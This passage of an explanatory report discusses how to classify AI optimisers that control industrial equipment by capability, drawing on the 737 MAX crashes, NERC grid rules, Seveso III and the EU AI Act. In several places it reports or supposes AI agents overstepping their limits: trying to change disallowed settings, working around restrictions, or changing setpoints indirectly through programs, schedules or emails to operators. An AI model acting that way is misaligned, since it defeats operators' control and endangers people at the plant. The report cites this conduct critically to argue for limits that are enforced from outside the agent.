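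Boeing's simulator tests did not check the assumption properly. The NTSB found that they reproduced the tail's movement but not the sensor fault behind it, which in the real flights also set off several confusing alarms at once. A later investigation by the US House of Representatives found that Boeing had a warning as early as 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, but did not raise the grade.

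A classification based on purpose would probably have done no better, since Boeing described MCAS as a way to improve handling. The problem was that the effect of MCAS was misjudged, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing employees. Boeing had a commercial interest in a function that needed no extra training. After the first crash, the FAA itself estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS was not changed. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months later.

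The redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and can't push harder than the pilots can pull. Pilots must now also practise in a simulator before they fly the MAX.

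## Classification by capability: authority, reach and general ability

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing reduced what the MCAS software could do but kept its purpose. Capability-based classification makes the same distinction, sorting systems by what they can do rather than by what their makers want them for. "Capability" can mean at least three things.

Authority covers which equipment a system can command and whether it can override limits. Reach is how much a system controls and how fast it acts compared with the people who might stop it. General ability is the range of tasks it can do. A boiler controller has authority over a flame even though it can do only one task. A chatbot that can explain how a boiler works can't light one unless someone connects it to the boiler.

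The hypothetical reactor, which has an alarm at 90 °C and an automatic shutdown at 100 °C, shows how much authority matters. Suppose its optimiser mistakenly selects a temperature of 105 °C.

| What the optimiser can do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Advise the operator | Nothing, unless the operator agrees |
| Change the setpoint between 75 and 85 °C | Separate code refuses the command |
| Change the setpoint freely | The reactor heats up until it shuts down at 100 °C |
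| Change the setpoint and the shutdown temperature | The shutdown may not stop it |

Reach depends partly on speed. If the optimiser can heat the reactor by $r$ degrees a minute, the operator has

$$t=\frac{100-90}{r}$$

minutes between the alarm and the shutdown. At half a degree a minute that is 20 minutes, which is probably enough time to find the fault. At five degrees a minute it is two.

Regulators already use similar measures for the computers that run power grids and for sites that store dangerous substances, although they did not design either set of rules for AI.

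### The 15-minute rule for grid computers

*CIP-002-8* (2024), a draft of the latest standard from the grid standards body NERC, sets out which computers companies must protect against hackers. It covers any device whose loss or misuse would harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. Companies then classify their systems as low, medium or high impact, and systems in higher classes must meet more security requirements.

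NERC rates a power station's control system as medium impact if it could disrupt at least 1,500 MW of generation within 15 minutes. It gives the same rating to a system that can automatically disconnect at least 300 MW of customer demand in an emergency. The first system runs a business and the second is a protection layer, but NERC rates both by what they could do to the grid.

Function still plays some part, because companies start by identifying the systems that perform or support tasks the grid depends on. But a vendor can't take its software out of the medium class by describing it as a way to save fuel. Companies also can't count backup equipment in their favour, since NERC reasons that a spare computer does not remove a security weakness. By contrast, the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act let providers consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.

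FERC (2026), the US energy regulator, approved the latest version of the standard in March. It includes a new definition of a control centre, which NERC wanted because companies disagreed about what "control" meant, as opposed to formal authority. A company that owns power lines now has a control centre if it can remotely operate equipment at two or more locations. On the same principle, an optimiser's authority would include every setting its account can change, even if its instructions tell it to leave most of them alone. There is good reason to count it that way, because Joo and Kim's agents often tried to change settings that their run did not allow.

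This kind of classification can take little work. FERC estimated that the new version would mean two hours of extra paperwork for each of 1,573 companies and four hours for another 100. That estimate covers only the change to an existing classification system, not the security measures. But an inspector can check rated output and line voltage without asking a vendor what its product is for.

### Dangerous substances by the tonne

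A grid threshold measures what a computer can disrupt. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, sorts sites into two tiers by how much harm their contents could do, based on the largest quantity of each dangerous substance likely to be present at one time.

| Substance | Lower tier from | Upper tier from |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen sulphide | 5 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Hydrogen | 5 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
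| Chlorine | 10 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Ammonia | 50 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Petrol and similar fuels | 2,500 tonnes | 25,000 tonnes |

All these sites must notify the authorities and have a written policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier sites must also produce a detailed safety report.

A site can qualify even if it holds less than the limit of every substance. For each type of hazard, the operator divides each quantity $q_i$ by its limit $Q_i$ and adds the results. The site is covered if

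$$\sum_i\frac{q_i}{Q_i}\ge1$$

For example, 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of ammonia give 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the site belongs in the lower tier. Operators must also count substances that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control.

Under the directive, a waterworks that keeps 10 tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water has the same basic duties as a factory that keeps the same amount to make plastics. The directive exempts military sites, offshore drilling and most pipelines, but within its scope the owner's aims make no difference. An inspector can check the quantities against tank sizes and delivery records.

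In 2022 the directive covered 11,059 sites, 43% of them in the upper tier, according to the European Commission's *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). Inspectors visited about 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, and the rest on a schedule based on their hazards. They visited 86% of lower-tier sites at least once every three years. The European Commission (2025) reports an average of fewer than 22 major accidents a year between 2019 and 2022, or about one for every 500 sites. This rate can't show whether the limits are in the right place, because the directive defines a major accident as one at a site it covers.

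Correct classification also does not ensure that safeguards work. Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot could hold about 4,400 tonnes of petrol, enough on its own to put a site in the lower tier under today's rules. An earlier version of those rules already covered the depot when the tank's unlocked switch failed.

### Where to draw the line

Chlorine's properties don't change when a site's stock rises from 9.9 to 10 tonnes. Wood (2009), in *The Seveso II experience in the application of generic substance criteria*, reviewed the previous directive for the Commission's research centre and called its limits for broad categories of substances "highly imperfect proxies for hazard potential". The limits took no account of how a site processed a substance or how often that substance had caused accidents, so the rules covered some sites unnecessarily and missed others.

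The alternative, listing substances by name, also had problems. The original Seveso Directive relied mainly on a list of 180 substances, which was very clear but hard to keep accurate and caused political disputes. The EU therefore switched to general properties such as toxicity and kept a shorter list for special cases. The AI Act's list of sensitive uses has the same strength and weakness as the old Seveso list.

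NERC's limits don't mark a natural boundary either. It has used 300 MW since the first version of its security standards. For control centres that operate power lines, it gives each line points according to its voltage and sets the limit for medium impact at 6,000 points. Before choosing that figure, NERC studied 22 companies, some above it and some below. It found none with an effect on the grid serious enough to justify the medium class. The limit may therefore be cautious, but the study provides no evidence that danger begins at 6,000 points.

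Fixed limits also give companies a reason to divide their systems. *Thoughts on NERC CIP v5 Unit Splits* (2012) discusses power stations above 1,500 MW whose owners separate the controls so that no single system can cause a problem for the grid within 15 minutes. For example, if an owner replaces one control system that runs four 500 MW generators with two systems that run two each, neither can disrupt more than 1,000 MW, and both drop to low impact.

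This may be what a regulator wants, because a fault in one system now stops only half the station. But if both systems run the same optimiser and receive the same faulty update, the station can still lose 2,000 MW. The owner also has to show that the two halves are separate, which, according to the 2012 article, can be much more open-ended than following the security rules.

Seveso III is harder to avoid by splitting a site because it counts everything one operator controls at a location, however many installations there are. Authorities must also identify neighbouring sites where one accident could make another more likely or worse, and the operators of those sites must share information.

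Many small systems with different owners are harder to classify. Most grid computers covered by NERC's standards are classed as low-impact, but an attacker who took over many at once could do much more damage. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) therefore approved stronger minimum protections for low-impact systems, such as checking the identity of remote users. Two members of the public objected that companies would have to detect malicious messages but not necessarily respond to them.

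Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, told the American Public Power Association that a growing share of the equipment that runs the grid is outside the medium and high classes. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposes a new category of registered company for large data centres. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) recommends only continued monitoring for car chargers and for firms that control many small devices together. If one firm controlled half a million chargers, its reach would be 3.5 GW, more than twice the limit for a power station. If ten unconnected firms controlled 50,000 each, no firm's reach would exceed 350 MW, but all the cars could still start charging at midnight.

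### Training compute and the boiler

The AI Act already contains a threshold based on general ability. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Its developer must then assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The number of calculations is a proxy for ability, which is harder to measure.

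For many neural networks, a common estimate of the training calculations is

$$C\approx6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the network and $D$ is the number of pieces of data it learns from. A language model with 400 billion values that learns from 15 trillion fragments of text needs about $3.6\times10^{25}$ calculations, which is over the threshold. A boiler controller with 10,000 values that learns from 100 million sensor readings needs about $6\times10^{12}$. It is more than a trillion times below the threshold, and it could still fill a house with carbon monoxide.

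Lawmakers intended the threshold for models with so many possible uses that nobody can list them in advance, whereas a boiler controller has a known function. Training compute can't identify dangerous optimisers, because it doesn't measure what equipment a system can command or what would happen if a command were wrong.

### A general-purpose agent told to save energy

General ability matters much more once someone connects a general-purpose agent to equipment. Suppose a developer sells an AI agent for office work and programming, and a plant manager gives it a login to the control system and tells it to cut energy use by 5%. The agent is now an optimiser, but the manager could give it a different job at any time, so the purpose its developer declared before the sale is a very poor guide to the danger.

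The agent's authority is also harder to establish. A conventional controller can change only the outputs engineers have wired to it. An agent that isn't allowed to change a setpoint might write a program that changes it, edit a schedule that another system follows, or ask an operator by email to change it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. An instruction to stay within limits is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do so. A regulator could reasonably count a limit only if something outside the agent's control enforces it, such as fixed code or a missing connection.

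Two trials made public in 2026 come close to giving a general-purpose agent unrestricted access to a dangerous plant, but neither shows what such an agent would do. Joo and Kim's agents ran a plant that only dried air, and Honeywell designed its agents for control rooms.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the provider's duties can pass to a customer, including when the system is general-purpose. Who has those duties depends on how the developer sells the agent and how the customer uses it.

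| Situation | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|
| The developer promotes the agent for controlling gas networks, and it counts as high-risk there | The developer |
| The developer rules out high-risk uses, but a gas network makes the agent a safety component | The gas network |
| A chemical plant uses the agent in a way that is outside the high-risk categories | Nobody |
| The agent becomes a safety component of a machine | Depends on rules the Commission has yet to write |

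The last row follows from the decision to move machinery to Section B of Annex I, because Article 25 does not apply directly to products in that section.

When a customer takes over, the original developer stops being the provider of that particular system but keeps some duties, which the European Union strengthened in July 2026. The developer must normally hand over technical documents, explain the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and give the new provider access for testing. But it owes none of this under Article 25(2) if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

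That exemption is fair to a developer who never wanted its agent used in a gas network, but it could leave the network's operator legally responsible for a model it can't examine. Article 25(4) might help, because it requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any AI model used in it. The exemption applies only to Article 25(2), so the operator could argue that it is still entitled to an agreement. A developer that had forbidden the use would probably reply that it had supplied nothing for that purpose.

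### Combining authority with the hazard

Classifying systems by authority alone would include far too many. A mistake by Ali and colleagues' hotel-room controller, for example, would usually cause no more than an uncomfortable night. The quantity of chlorine at a site is also an incomplete measure, because software that only prints a monthly energy report can't release it. A regulator could combine the two measures.

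| What the AI can do | Little that could injure anyone | Enough to kill people |
|---|---|---|
| Advise people | No special duties | Check how far people rely on it |
| Change settings within limits it can't alter | No special duties | Assess the dangers inside those limits |
| Alter the limits, or act before anyone can stop it | Basic checks | Strictest duties |

Classification by capability could serve as a quick first screen, so that only systems in the right-hand column needed a full hazard analysis. It would also give vendors a reason to make plants safer, because they could move an optimiser to a lighter class by removing its ability to change a shutdown temperature. Changing only the marketing material would not make the plant safer.

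In the EU, regulators could use the Seveso tiers to measure hazard at industrial sites. They would then have about 11,000 sites to consider instead of millions of thermostats, and the rule would cover the chemical plants and fuel depots that the AI Act's infrastructure list leaves out. Operators must already notify the authorities in advance of significant changes to processes that use dangerous substances. In these notices, they could also list which settings an AI system can change and how quickly, and they could update the list whenever they gave the system more access.

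EU lawmakers have already written a rule that doesn't depend only on a system's intended purpose, though for a very different danger. The July 2026 amendments ban the sale of AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies if that is the system's intended purpose, or if its design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and repeatable result and it lacks adequate safeguards. A similar rule for optimisers could cover any system that can foreseeably push equipment past a safe limit and has no adequate safeguard to stop it.

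The combined approach would still miss some of the hazards that classification by purpose misses. A threshold based on tonnes of listed chemicals would not cover the Sherbrooke hospital, where Legionella grew in a heat exchanger, so a regulator would need a different measure of hazard for hot water. A delivery app has no authority over equipment, so the rule would cover it only if its reach included the riders who follow its instructions.
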